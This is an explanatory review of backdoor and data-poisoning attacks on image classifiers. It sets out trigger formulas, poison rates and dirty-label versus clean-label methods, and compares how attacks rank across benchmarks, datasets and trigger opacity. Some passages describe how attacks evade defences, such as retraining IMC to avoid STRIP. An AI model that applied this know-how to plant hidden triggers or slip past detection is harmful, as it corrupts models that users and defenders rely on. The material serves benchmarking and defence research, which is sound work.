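# How backdoor attack rankings change with dataset, model architecture, poison rate and training recipe

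## How backdoor attacks on image classifiers work and how they are scored

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choice when a particular pattern is present. On an image classifier, this pattern is called the trigger and may be a sticker, a faint overlay or a slight distortion of the picture. The class that the attacker wants the model to report is the target class. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when a special sticker appeared on them. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. A user who has paid someone else to train a model will usually test it on held-back images and reject it if it scores badly, but a backdoored model with such a small loss of accuracy passes this test.

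Dozens of attacks have followed, and researchers tend to test a new attack under conditions they choose themselves. Two public benchmark suites run many attacks under shared conditions. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes eight attacks. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also started with eight, and its extended version (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes twenty. These suites make it possible to rank attacks, but the ranking changes with the dataset, the network, the share of poisoned images and the training procedure.

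### A white square on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplane, cat and truck. The *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the settings and results for the simplest attack on it, named after the BadNets paper. The attacker picks 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, a poison rate of 10%, and paints a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of each, covering 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels. The attacker then changes their labels to class 0, airplane. If all 5,000 come from the other nine classes, the training set then holds 10,000 images labelled "airplane", and half of them show a cat, a truck or something else with a white square in the corner.

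Training then runs as usual, adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error on all 50,000 images. The white square is the only feature the altered images share that predicts their label. The finished model classifies 91.32% of ordinary test images correctly, against 93.90% for the same network trained without poisoned images. With the square added, the model classifies 95.03% of test images from the other nine classes as "airplane".

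Gu and colleagues explain with a thought experiment why one network can hold both behaviours. Imagine two networks side by side, one that recognises objects and one that only looks for the trigger, with a last layer that lets the second overrule the first. An attacker cannot normally add the second network, because the user fixes the architecture, so a single set of weights has to do both jobs. Pang and colleagues write the two jobs as one quantity to minimise, averaged over the training images:

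ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ ℓ(f(x), y)

Here f is the network, x an image with true label y, x′ the same image with the trigger, t the target class and ℓ the training loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The first term rewards the backdoor, the second rewards ordinary accuracy, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. An attacker who can only alter data cannot set λ, but the poison rate has much the same effect. If a share p of the images carries the trigger, ordinary training weights the two terms in the ratio p to 1 − p, so λ = (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at a poison rate of 10% and 999 at 0.1%.

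Networks often learn the backdoor before the real classes. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the training loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. They attribute this to poisoned images all pulling the weights towards the same class, while clean images pull them towards many. BadNets was an exception, though the model did eventually learn its backdoor. They suspect that the BadNets patch is too small to withstand augmentation, the random alteration of images during training.

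### The trigger formula

One formula covers most triggers:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ [(1 − a) x + a p]

The mask m is 1 at the pixels where the trigger sits and 0 elsewhere, p is the trigger's pattern, a is its opacity between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Each pixel inside the mask becomes a mixture of the original and the pattern, and the rest of the image is unchanged. For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the pattern is white (255). At opacity 1 the pixel turns fully white. At opacity 0.2 it becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, which is somewhat brighter but easy to overlook.

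The BadNets square has a nine-pixel mask and an opacity of 1. Blended, another early attack, has a mask that covers the whole image. BackdoorBench runs it with a Hello Kitty picture as the pattern and an opacity of 0.2. Some attacks bend or recolour the image instead of laying something over it, and they fit the formula only if the pattern p can depend on x.

TrojanZoo uses different notation. Its mask marks the pixels that stay unchanged, and it calls α "transparency". In its printed formula a larger α makes the trigger stronger, but in its experiments a larger α makes the trigger fainter, so a transparency of 0.8 in its results is an opacity of 0.2.

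### Three scores

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Images from the target class are excluded because the target label is correct for them even with the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their true class.

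The white-square model shows how the three fit together. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. A clean accuracy of 91.32% means 9,132 correct answers on the unaltered images. Adding the square to the 9,000 images that are not airplanes gives these counts:

| Model's answer | Images | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 8,553 | 95.03% | ASR |
| The true class | 420 | 4.67% | Robust accuracy |
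| Some third class | 27 | 0.30% | none |

ASR and robust accuracy can never add up to more than 100%, and without a defence their sum is usually close to 100%. Robust accuracy therefore becomes informative once someone tries to repair the model. In one of the 2022 tests, Wu and colleagues took a model with a Label-Consistent backdoor and applied fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons with low activation on clean images and then briefly retrains the model on clean data. ASR dropped from 99.92% to 0.44%, but robust accuracy was only 13.32%. The model almost never gave the attacker's answer, but it still misclassified most triggered images.

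### What the attacker controls

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker changes part of the training data and the victim trains the model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which introduced the Blended attack, reported an ASR above 97% with only 115 poisoned images, and test accuracy close to that of a clean model. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also trains the model and gives the victim the finished version. The attacker can therefore adjust the trigger and the weights together, or add loss terms that hide the backdoor.

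The same attack can be carried out by poisoning the data or by controlling training. Gu and colleagues assumed a dishonest training provider who could change the learning rate or even set weights by hand, but their attack, BadNets, needs only altered images and labels, so BackdoorBench runs it as data poisoning. TrojanZoo always assumes that the victim uses a ready-made model, so its attacker retrains a clean network on triggered images and supplies the result to the victim.

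Attacks also differ in whether they change labels. BadNets is a dirty-label attack, which relabels images from other classes as the target class, so a person looking through the "airplane" folder would find trucks in it. A clean-label attack alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. This makes it harder to spot but also harder to make work, because the network can learn the label from the airplane itself and ignore the trigger. It also cannot poison more images than the target class contains. Label-Consistent makes the airplane harder to learn from by adding a small computed disturbance to the image. The image still looks like an airplane to a person, but a clean network's internal features for it resemble those of another class, so the trigger becomes the easier thing to learn.

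The table lists the attacks that matter for the rankings. TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench abbreviate some of them differently, so the table uses full names unless the short form is the usual one. For attacks in both suites, the last column follows BackdoorBench.

| Attack | What the trigger looks like | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small solid patch in a fixed place | Data, dirty-label |
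| Blended | Faint second picture over the whole image | Data, dirty-label |
| SIG (sinusoidal signal) | Faint regular stripes over the whole image | Data, clean-label |
| Label-Consistent | Patch on slightly disturbed images of the target class | Data, clean-label |
| Low-Frequency | Smooth overlay without sharp edges | Data, dirty-label |
| SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack) | Hidden text string, encoded as faint noise that differs from image to image | Data, dirty-label |
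| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | Training |
| Input-Aware | Visible pattern that a second network generates for each image | Training |
| BppAttack | Reduced colour palette | Training |
| TrojanNN | Patch with a pattern computed to excite chosen neurons | Training |
| Latent Backdoor | Patch; training ties it to the target class's internal features, so that the backdoor survives later retraining | Training |
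| IMC (Input-Model Co-optimization) | Patch that the attacker optimises jointly with the model | Training |
| ABE (Adversarial-Backdoor-Embedding) | Patch; training makes triggered and clean images look alike inside the network | Training |
| Reflection | Another picture, as if reflected in a window | Data, clean-label |
| Targeted-Backdoor | Patch in a random place during training | Training |
| ESB (Embarrassingly-Simple-Backdoor) | Patch that an added module recognises | Training and architecture |

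Even an attack's full name can be misleading. Blended in BackdoorBench and Targeted-Backdoor in TrojanZoo both come from the same 2017 paper, but Blended lays a faint picture over the whole image, while Targeted-Backdoor adds a patch whose position varies.

### Datasets and networks

Most of the comparisons use four datasets. The figures in this table are from Wu and colleagues, except the CIFAR-100 image size and the average per class, which is calculated from their figures. The last column gives the clean accuracy of one residual network trained without poisoned data.

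| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Average per class | Image size in pixels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 32 × 32 | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 32 × 32 | 70.51% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | 912 | 32 × 32 | 98.46% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 64 × 64 | 57.28% |

CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has finer-grained classes. Both versions of BackdoorBench list its images as 64 × 64, but they are actually 32 × 32, as TrojanZoo states. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. TrojanZoo also uses a separate ten-class subset of ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, which is a different test from Tiny ImageNet. Image size matters to a patch attack because the 3 × 3 square fills about 0.9% of a 32 × 32 image but about 0.2% of a 64 × 64 one.

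The networks belong to a few families. Residual networks, or ResNets, pass an image through many layers of small learned filters and add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. BackdoorBench's standard model, PreAct-ResNet18, is a ResNet. VGG networks stack filters without shortcuts. The 2022 BackdoorBench used a VGG-19 without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, and the 2024 version used one with it, so their VGG results come from slightly different networks. DenseNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and ConvNeXt are also built from learned filters.

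Vision transformers instead cut the image into tiles, 16 × 16 pixels in BackdoorBench's model, and learn which tiles to relate to each other. Wu and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on ImageNet. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels after inserting the trigger, so the 3 × 3 square became 21 × 21.

### From success rates to a ranking

The usual ranking lists attacks from the highest ASR to the lowest under one set of conditions. This works when the scores are well spread out, but often they aren't. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, six of the eight attacks in the 2022 supplement score between 97.86% and 99.92%. Blended and Label-Consistent tie at 99.92%. SIG beats Input-Aware by 98.27% to 98.26%, a difference of one test image out of 9,000.

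This is a ceiling effect, in which several attacks score close to 100% and their order means little. ASR also doesn't measure how much an attack reduces accuracy on clean images. The two attacks tied for the highest ASR have clean accuracies of 93.47% and 84.59%, and a user who checked the model before accepting it would be much more likely to reject the second.

ASR also has a floor, because any classifier makes mistakes and a few of them land on the target class by accident. WaNet at a poison rate of 0.5% has an ASR of 1.12% and a robust accuracy of 91.24%, so the trigger has hardly any effect. If two attacks both score this low, both have failed, and it makes little sense to rank them.

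Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of attacks and check whether the same one is ahead in both rankings. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite order and n attacks,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Four dirty-label attacks from the same supplement, again on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, make an example:

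| Attack | ASR at 5% poison | Rank | ASR at 0.5% poison | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.61% | 1 | 93.30% | 1 |
| SSBA | 94.91% | 2 | 35.67% | 4 |
| Input-Aware | 90.20% | 3 | 56.06% | 2 |
| BadNets | 88.74% | 4 | 50.06% | 3 |

Blended leads the other three attacks in both columns, and Input-Aware leads BadNets in both, so four of the six pairs keep the same order. SSBA is ahead of Input-Aware and BadNets at 5% but behind both at 0.5%. These two pairs are rank reversals, meaning that their order flips when the conditions change. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

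With only four attacks there are 24 possible orders, and 9 of them would give a tau of 0.33 or more against any fixed ranking, so chance alone would produce this much agreement more than a third of the time. Tau also ignores the size of the gaps between attacks' scores. SSBA's fall from 94.91% to 35.67% reverses two pairs, and two trivial swaps among attacks at 99% would lower tau by the same amount. The formula above counts an exact tie as neither agreement nor disagreement, and a common variant, tau-b, corrects the denominator for ties. Tau-b doesn't correct for near-ties such as SIG and Input-Aware, so when attacks score close to 100%, a low tau between two rankings may reflect only a handful of test images.

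## Three views of what an attack ranking tells us

Researchers who build benchmarks disagree about what it means when one attack scores 95% and another scores 60%. Some credit the design of the attack. Others blame the inconsistent conditions under which papers test their attacks. A third group thinks the gap is real, but only for the dataset, network and poison rate that produced it. All of them complain that published tests are too inconsistent to compare, so the dispute is mainly about what differences remain once every attack faces the same test.

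### Design as the main source of strength

TrojanZoo, which Pang and colleagues released in 2020 and published in 2022, makes the best case that an attack's ranking reflects its design. It sorts its eight attacks by what the attacker can optimise, meaning adjust by computation rather than choose in advance. BadNets optimises only the model, TrojanNN also partly optimises the trigger, and IMC optimises both together. Pang and colleagues expect joint optimisation to work best because improving either the trigger or the model makes the other more effective.

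For each attack and setting, they built ten backdoored models, tested each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, and averaged the results. When they varied the trigger's size or opacity, they kept every attack's loss of clean accuracy below 3%. Otherwise an attack could reach a higher ASR by reducing clean accuracy further.

Their most direct test varied only the optimisation. They ran BadNets with a fixed trigger, with a trigger optimised before training, and with trigger and model optimised together. Optimisation mattered most when the trigger was faint. At an opacity of 0.1, joint optimisation raised the ASR by more than 60 percentage points over the fixed trigger.

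Comparisons between whole attacks support the same conclusion. Fine-pruning cut BadNets' ASR from 93.3% by 82.9 points, but cut IMC's from 100% by only 26.9 points. On 224-pixel images with a faint trigger, IMC was the only attack that worked. Pang and colleagues therefore recommend testing defences in stages of rising difficulty, first against attacks that optimise only the model, then against attacks that partly optimise the trigger, then against attacks that optimise both together, and finally against an attack built to evade the defence being tested.

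They do not name an overall winner, however. Their summary of the attacks is a set of trade-offs between effectiveness, stealth and the ability to survive transfer to a new task. Four of the attacks show why:

| Attack | ASR with a faint trigger | ASR after the victim retrains every layer | ASR after transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | Triggered images that STRIP detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 30.4% | 77.0% | 7% |
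| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 13% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 95.3% | 10.0% | 91% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 88.7% | 14.3% | 99% |

The first two columns of scores use a trigger with an opacity of 0.2, and the last two use an opaque trigger. BadNets ranks last in the first column but first by a wide margin after transfer. Pang and colleagues suggest that the stronger attacks fit their trigger and model so closely to the training data that the backdoor doesn't carry over to other data.

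STRIP is a defence that mixes each incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually steady. A powerful trigger dominates the mixture, so the strongest attacks are the easiest to catch. Another defence, Neural Cleanse, looks for a class that images from all other classes can be pushed into with an unusually small change. It gives BadNets an anomaly score of 3.08 and IMC only 1.66, below the usual alarm level of 2. IMC is therefore harder to detect than BadNets with Neural Cleanse but easier to detect with STRIP. An attacker who knows STRIP is in use can retrain IMC to avoid it, and with a 6 × 6 trigger this cut STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 points.

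One of TrojanZoo's own experiments fits poorly with the design view. When Pang and colleagues replaced the 3 × 3 square trigger with nine pixels scattered at random, BadNets rose from 72.4% to 97.6% and IMC fell from 100% to 94.5%. The new order means little with both scores so close to 100%, but a gap of almost 28 points disappeared although the attacks optimised in the same way as before. Trigger shape is also part of an attack's design, but the result still counts against ranking attacks by their degree of optimisation alone.

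The evidence also covers only attackers who supply the finished model. Joint optimisation requires that control, so an attacker who can only add images to a training set can't run IMC.

### Inconsistent tests as the main source of the ranking

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues argue in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (ICML 2021) that inconsistent experiments have made comparisons between attacks misleading. They study six methods that alter training data, only two of which are backdoors. The first, Clean Label Backdoor, is an early version of the attack that BackdoorBench calls Label-Consistent. The second, Hidden Trigger Backdoor, keeps the patch out of the training set and uses it only at test time. It slightly alters training images of the attacker's target class until a network's internal features for them resemble those of patched images from another class.

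The other four, Feature Collision, Convex Polytope, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, are targeted poisoning attacks without a trigger. They make the model misclassify one particular test image, which the attacker never modifies. Their results are evidence about how fragile poisoning experiments are, but we can't use them to determine which backdoor is stronger.

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the original experiments behind four of the methods:

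| Method | Trigger | Optimizer | Augmentation | Victim's training | Smallest cap on pixel change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | No | Adam | No | Fine-tuning | None |
| Convex Polytope | No | Adam | No | Fine-tuning | 25.5 |
| Clean Label Backdoor | Yes | SGD | Yes | From scratch | 8 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Yes | SGD | No | Fine-tuning | 16 |

Adam and SGD are two standard ways to update a network's weights. No two rows of the table match. The paper that introduced Convex Polytope compared it with Feature Collision, but one method worked under a hard cap on the change to each pixel and the other under a softer penalty on the total change. The samples were also small. Feature Collision's original experiments had 30 trials each, Convex Polytope's had 50, and the Hidden Trigger paper reported ten on CIFAR-10. The Feature Collision and Convex Polytope experiments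 also relied largely on a single pair of classes.

To measure how much the test setup matters, Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt each original test in one framework with 100 trials, then changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer, the augmentation, the victim's network or the cap on pixel changes. Most changes lowered attack success, and some methods lost far more than others. Hidden Trigger Backdoor fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used a ResNet-18. Schwarzschild and colleagues distrust rankings assembled from separate papers because few of these choices are related to the idea behind an attack.

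They also argue that the poison rate alone is not a sufficient measure of the attacker's budget. When they held it at 1% and enlarged the training set, the success curves of Feature Collision and Convex Polytope crossed. An attack can therefore have different chances of success in two papers that report the same poison rate.

Their remedy is a shared benchmark. Every method must keep its changes to training images within 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, and backdoors may use any 5 × 5 patch. A seeded random list sets the classes and images, so they are the same for every method. In one mode, the victim trains a network from scratch. In the other, the victim freezes a network already trained on clean data and trains only a new final layer on a set that contains the poison. The attacker can use one known network, and in the second mode the benchmark also tests the poison on networks the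 attacker has not seen.

The success rate here is measured over repeated trials, each of which retrains a model and checks one target image. A score of 50% means 50 successes in 100 trials, with a standard error of 5 points. TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench instead measure ASR by testing many triggered images on each model.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the attacks "are not easily ranked" even under shared conditions. When models are trained from scratch, Witches' Brew beats Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 (26% to 2.33%) but loses to it on TinyImageNet (32% to 44%). Both methods are triggerless, however. The two backdoors never exceed 10% in the shared tests, and their results are too close to rank. Clean Label Backdoor had led by 86% to 69% in the rebuilt original tests, but that lead disappeared in the shared ones. This supports the complaint about published rankings, though it doesn't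 show how two backdoors that both work would compare.

A benchmark's ranking can also depend on a typing error. For Feature Collision on TinyImageNet, when the attacker doesn't know the network, the paper prints 2%, but Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues list 32% on the benchmark's official page. Bullseye Polytope scores 10.5% in both places, so it beats Feature Collision only in the paper.

### Rankings that hold only in their own setting

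Testing all attacks under the same conditions removes unfair advantages, but someone still has to choose those conditions. Capping image changes at 8 brightness levels favours attacks that need only slight changes, and a 1% poison rate favours attacks that need few poisoned images. If attacks respond differently to such choices, no single test is neutral, and the natural response is to publish results for many tests.

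BackdoorBench takes this approach. In 2022, Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks against nine defences and also with no defence, at five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, on five networks and four datasets, for a total of 8 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 8,000 combinations. The 800 combinations with no defence give 100 rankings of the eight attacks, one for each setting of poison rate, network and dataset. A reader who trains a particular network on traffic signs can look up that case instead of relying on an average that includes photograph datasets and other networks.

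The protocol keeps the basic training settings the same where possible. In their supplement, Wu and colleagues list SGD, batches of 128 images and 100 epochs on both CIFAR datasets, with a separate learning-rate schedule for attacks that control training. They do not retune each attack for each setting. They leave out methods with many steps or settings that are hard to reproduce, so the ranking covers attacks that were both prominent and practical to implement. Two defences have no reported results on VGG-19, one because it needs batch normalisation and the other because it was unstable without it.

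The extended 2024 version has a larger, less regular grid. Wu and colleagues evaluated twelve attacks against sixteen defences at the same five poison rates, on four networks and four datasets. They report 11,492 attack-defence pairs, about three quarters of the 15,360 in a full grid. Some gaps are unavoidable, since a clean-label attack can't poison 5% of CIFAR-100 when each class holds only 1% of the images. PreAct-ResNet18 is the only network that appears unchanged in both versions, which limits direct comparison between them.

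The software has since grown, but the number of evaluated pairs has stayed at 11,492. When Wu and colleagues posted the first preprint of the extended version in January 2024, the code had 16 attacks and 27 defences. By July it had 20 attacks and 32 defences. The version published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in August 2025 has the same numbers of each, with 23 analysis tools instead of 18. The four attacks added between January and July 2024 (Adap-Blend, TaCT, BELT and Marksman) are therefore available to run but add nothing to the total of evaluated pairs. On the project's home page, BackdoorBench's *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Evaluating Backdoor Attacks and Defenses*, the maintainers promise to keep updating the online leaderboard and to supply the settings and trained models behind its results.

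Wu and colleagues don't go as far as the strict version of this view, on which nothing carries over from one setting to another. They identify some patterns that hold across datasets, using a score they call the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts ASR by 90 points and accuracy by 2 points scores (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. At a 5% poison rate on PreAct-ResNet18, most defences score high against BadNets and low against Blended on all four datasets. Blended does not optimise its trigger, so its resilience also counts against the expectation that the most heavily optimised attacks will rank highest.

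### What each view predicts when one factor changes

A simple sum makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose attack a, tested in setting s, scores

score(a, s) = M + D(a) + S(s) + I(a, s) + noise

M is the overall average. D(a) is what the attack's design adds in every setting, and S(s) is what the setting adds for every attack. I(a, s) is the interaction, the extra gain or loss of this attack in this setting. The sum fails near 0% and 100%, because scores can't pass those limits, but it shows which changes can reorder attacks. If augmentation lowers every attack's score by ten points, S falls and the order stays the same. If it lowers a patch attack's score by 40 points and a full-image overlay's by 5, the interaction differs between the two attacks and their order may flip.

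When two papers each test their own attack in their own setting, the difference between the scores includes the difference between the two values of S. A shared test removes that part but leaves the interaction. The three views amount to different bets on the size of these terms:

| View | If one factor changes and the rest stay fixed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Design decides (large D) | Scores move, but most pairs keep their order; jointly optimised attacks stay near the top, especially with faint triggers | Simple attacks overtake optimised ones by wide margins |
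| Test setups decide (S differs between papers) | Routine changes, such as a new optimizer, undo the order that the original papers reported | The original order survives under shared conditions |
| Each setting has its own ranking (large I) | Pairs change places by wide margins, and do so again when the experiment is repeated | One order holds across the grid, or the reversals vanish with a new random seed |

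The views also lead to different predictions in particular cases. Suppose the images get larger while the BadNets square stays at 3 × 3 pixels. If interactions are large, BadNets should become less effective relative to Blended, whose trigger grows with the image. If the ranking depends mainly on attack design, both attacks may become more or less effective, but the better one should stay ahead. Lowering the poison rate might weaken an attack whose trigger differs from image to image more than one with a fixed pattern, because the network has fewer examples from which to learn a harder pattern.

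Few comparisons change only one thing. Moving from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet changes the image size, the number of classes and the number of images per class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a better pair because they differ mainly in the number of classes and therefore in the number of images per class.

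## Rankings across datasets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a fairly clean test of whether the data alone can reorder attacks. Pang and colleagues ran all eight TrojanZoo attacks on both with a ResNet-18 and the same faint trigger, a 3 × 3 patch at an opacity of 0.2. In an appendix, Pang and colleagues add GTSRB with the same network and trigger. These are the success rates:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Rank | CIFAR-100 | Rank | GTSRB | Rank |
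|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMC | 100.0% | 1= | 98.8% | 1 | 97.6% | 2 |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 1= | 97.8% | 2 | 98.4% | 1 |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 3 | 89.8% | 3 | 71.7% | 3 |
| ABE | 74.3% | 4 | 67.9% | 4 | 68.4% | 4= |
| BadNets | 72.4% | 5 | 64.5% | 5 | 65.6% | 6 |
| Reflection | 52.1% | 6 | 42.8% | 6 | 0.9% | 7 |
| Targeted-Backdoor | 11.5% | 7 | 23.4% | 7 | 0.6% | 8 |
| ESB | 10.3% | 8 | 1.0% | 8 | 68.4% | 4= |

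Going from 10 to 100 classes lowers most scores but doesn't reverse the order of any two attacks. It only breaks the tie at the top, so 27 of the 28 pairs agree and tau is 0.96. We would expect this if an attack's design determines its rank.

The attacks rank in almost the same order on GTSRB as on CIFAR-100. IMC and Latent Backdoor swap places, but they are less than a point apart on both datasets. The only large change is ESB's rise from last place to a tie for fourth, which is probably a misprint. The table lists 68.41% for both ESB and its neighbour ABE, and ESB fails with the same faint patch on both CIFAR datasets. Tau between CIFAR-100 and GTSRB is 0.68 with ESB and 0.90 without it.

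Reflection's CIFAR-10 results are also inconsistent. Pang and colleagues report 52.1% in their comparison of datasets but 79.2% in three other tables that seem to use the same settings. At 79.2%, Reflection would rank above ABE and BadNets on CIFAR-10, although it scores more than 20 points below both on CIFAR-100. Tau would drop from 0.96 to 0.82.

The gaps between attacks change much more than the ranks. Reflection falls from 42.8% on CIFAR-100 to 0.9% on GTSRB. TrojanNN loses 18 points and BadNets gains one, so TrojanNN's lead over BadNets shrinks from 25 points to 6. The dataset affects some attacks more than others, but most pairs start far enough apart to keep their order.

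### The number of classes

Pang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes. They reason that pushing images from every class into a single class is harder when there are more classes, and they cite BadNets' loss of 7.9 points as an example.

Part of this loss may come from the way they count successes. In their tests, attacks that fail score about 10% on ten-class datasets, and ESB scores 1.0% on CIFAR-100. A trigger with no effect would get these scores if the test images included the target class, because a tenth or a hundredth of the images would already have the "right" answer. With K equally large classes, we can remove this head start:

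corrected ASR = (ASR − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

BadNets then scores 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% on CIFAR-100, a loss of 5.2 points instead of 7.9. Reflection's loss shrinks from 9.3 points to 4.6. The correction doesn't change the order of attacks within a dataset, but it makes the effect of extra classes look smaller.

The other scores don't follow the number of classes closely either. TrojanNN and Reflection do worse on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, although GTSRB's 43 classes put it between the two. Targeted-Backdoor's score doubles when the number of classes rises from 10 to 100.

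Two papers from 2026 also differ on how much attack success varies across datasets. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) plants a backdoor in an already trained network, with an ASR above 93% on CIFAR-10 but only 75.0% on GTSRB with a small convolutional network and 70.8% with a vision transformer. The paper attributes the drop to the larger number of classes competing in the network's last layer. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports an ASR above 97% for its own attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, at every poison rate tested. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a large number of classes may weaken some attacks but doesn't stop all of them.

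### Changes in opacity that look like changes in data

TrojanZoo's results on larger images seem to overturn the ranking. Pang and colleagues used their ten-class subset of ImageNet and a 20-class subset of VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, both at 224 × 224 pixels. The table sets these results beside those for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, faint 3 × 3 | ImageNet subset, opaque 3 × 3 | ImageNet subset, faint 7 × 7 | VGGFace2, opaque 25 × 25 |
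|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESB | 10.3% | 100.0% | Not available | 100.0% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 97.4% | 11.4% | 98.1% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 95.2% | 11.6% | 97.3% |
| Reflection | 52.1% | 94.6% | 11.2% | 92.3% |
| BadNets | 72.4% | 90.0% | 11.4% | 85.6% |
| Targeted-Backdoor | 11.5% | 82.8% | 11.4% | 88.8% |
| ABE | 74.3% | 82.6% | 12.0% | 72.7% |

ESB goes from last on CIFAR-10 to first on the ImageNet subset, but the trigger's opacity also changed, from 0.2 to 1. ESB's added module must recognise the trigger precisely, and Pang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the attack works only when the trigger is almost opaque. In their defence tests on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning lowered ESB's ASR by 100 points, so the ASR must have started at 100%. The change in opacity is therefore enough to explain ESB's rise.

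The same pattern appears when we compare whole rankings:

| Datasets compared | Opacity | Tau, all eight attacks | Tau without ESB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Faint in both | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 and GTSRB | Faint in both | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet subset and VGGFace2 | Opaque in both | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet subset | Faint, then opaque | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Attacks rank similarly on datasets tested at the same opacity, even when one dataset contains photographs of objects and the other contains faces. The rankings differ most when the opacity changes. The tau values are rough because so few attacks were compared, and several scores are close to 100%, but the gap between same-opacity and different-opacity comparisons is large.

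Pang and colleagues also tested five of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with the opaque 3 × 3 patch, which allows a fairer comparison with the ImageNet subset. BadNets scored lowest on both datasets, with 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.0% on the ImageNet subset. TrojanNN, Reflection, Latent Backdoor and IMC all scored 100% on CIFAR-10 and between 94.6% and 98.4% on the ImageNet subset. Because these four tie on CIFAR-10, we can't learn much by comparing their order across the two datasets.

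Strong attacks clearly separate in only one case. With a faint trigger, IMC and Latent Backdoor both score 100% on CIFAR-10, but on the ImageNet subset IMC scores 96.6% and Latent Backdoor only 11.4%. The trigger's opacity is 0.2 on both datasets, and the ImageNet patch is larger in pixels. Something about the larger, more varied images stops Latent Backdoor from working but not IMC. The remaining attacks all score between 11% and 12% on the ImageNet subset, little more than a useless trigger would, so the attacks below IMC can't be meaningfully ranked.

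### How much of the image the trigger covers

A square patch of k × k pixels covers k²/n² of an image that is n pixels wide and high, which gives these shares:

| Patch | 32 × 32 image | 64 × 64 image | 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.88% | 0.22% | 0.02% |
| 7 × 7 | 4.79% | 1.20% | 0.10% |
| 25 × 25 | 61.04% | 15.26% | 1.25% |

A patch that covers 0.88% of the image is 6 × 6 pixels when the image is 64 pixels wide and 21 × 21 when it is 224 pixels wide. If a patch's strength depended mainly on how much of the image it covers, a patch of fixed size should be much weaker on larger images.

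The evidence that attack success depends on how much of the image the patch covers is weaker for opaque patches. The 3 × 3 patch covers 1/49 as much of the image on the ImageNet subset as on CIFAR-10, but BadNets loses only 4.5 points. BadNets scores lower on VGGFace2 than on the ImageNet subset, even though the patch covers 69 times as much of the image. Coverage matters more when the patch is faint, since most attacks fail on the ImageNet subset even with a 7 × 7 patch.

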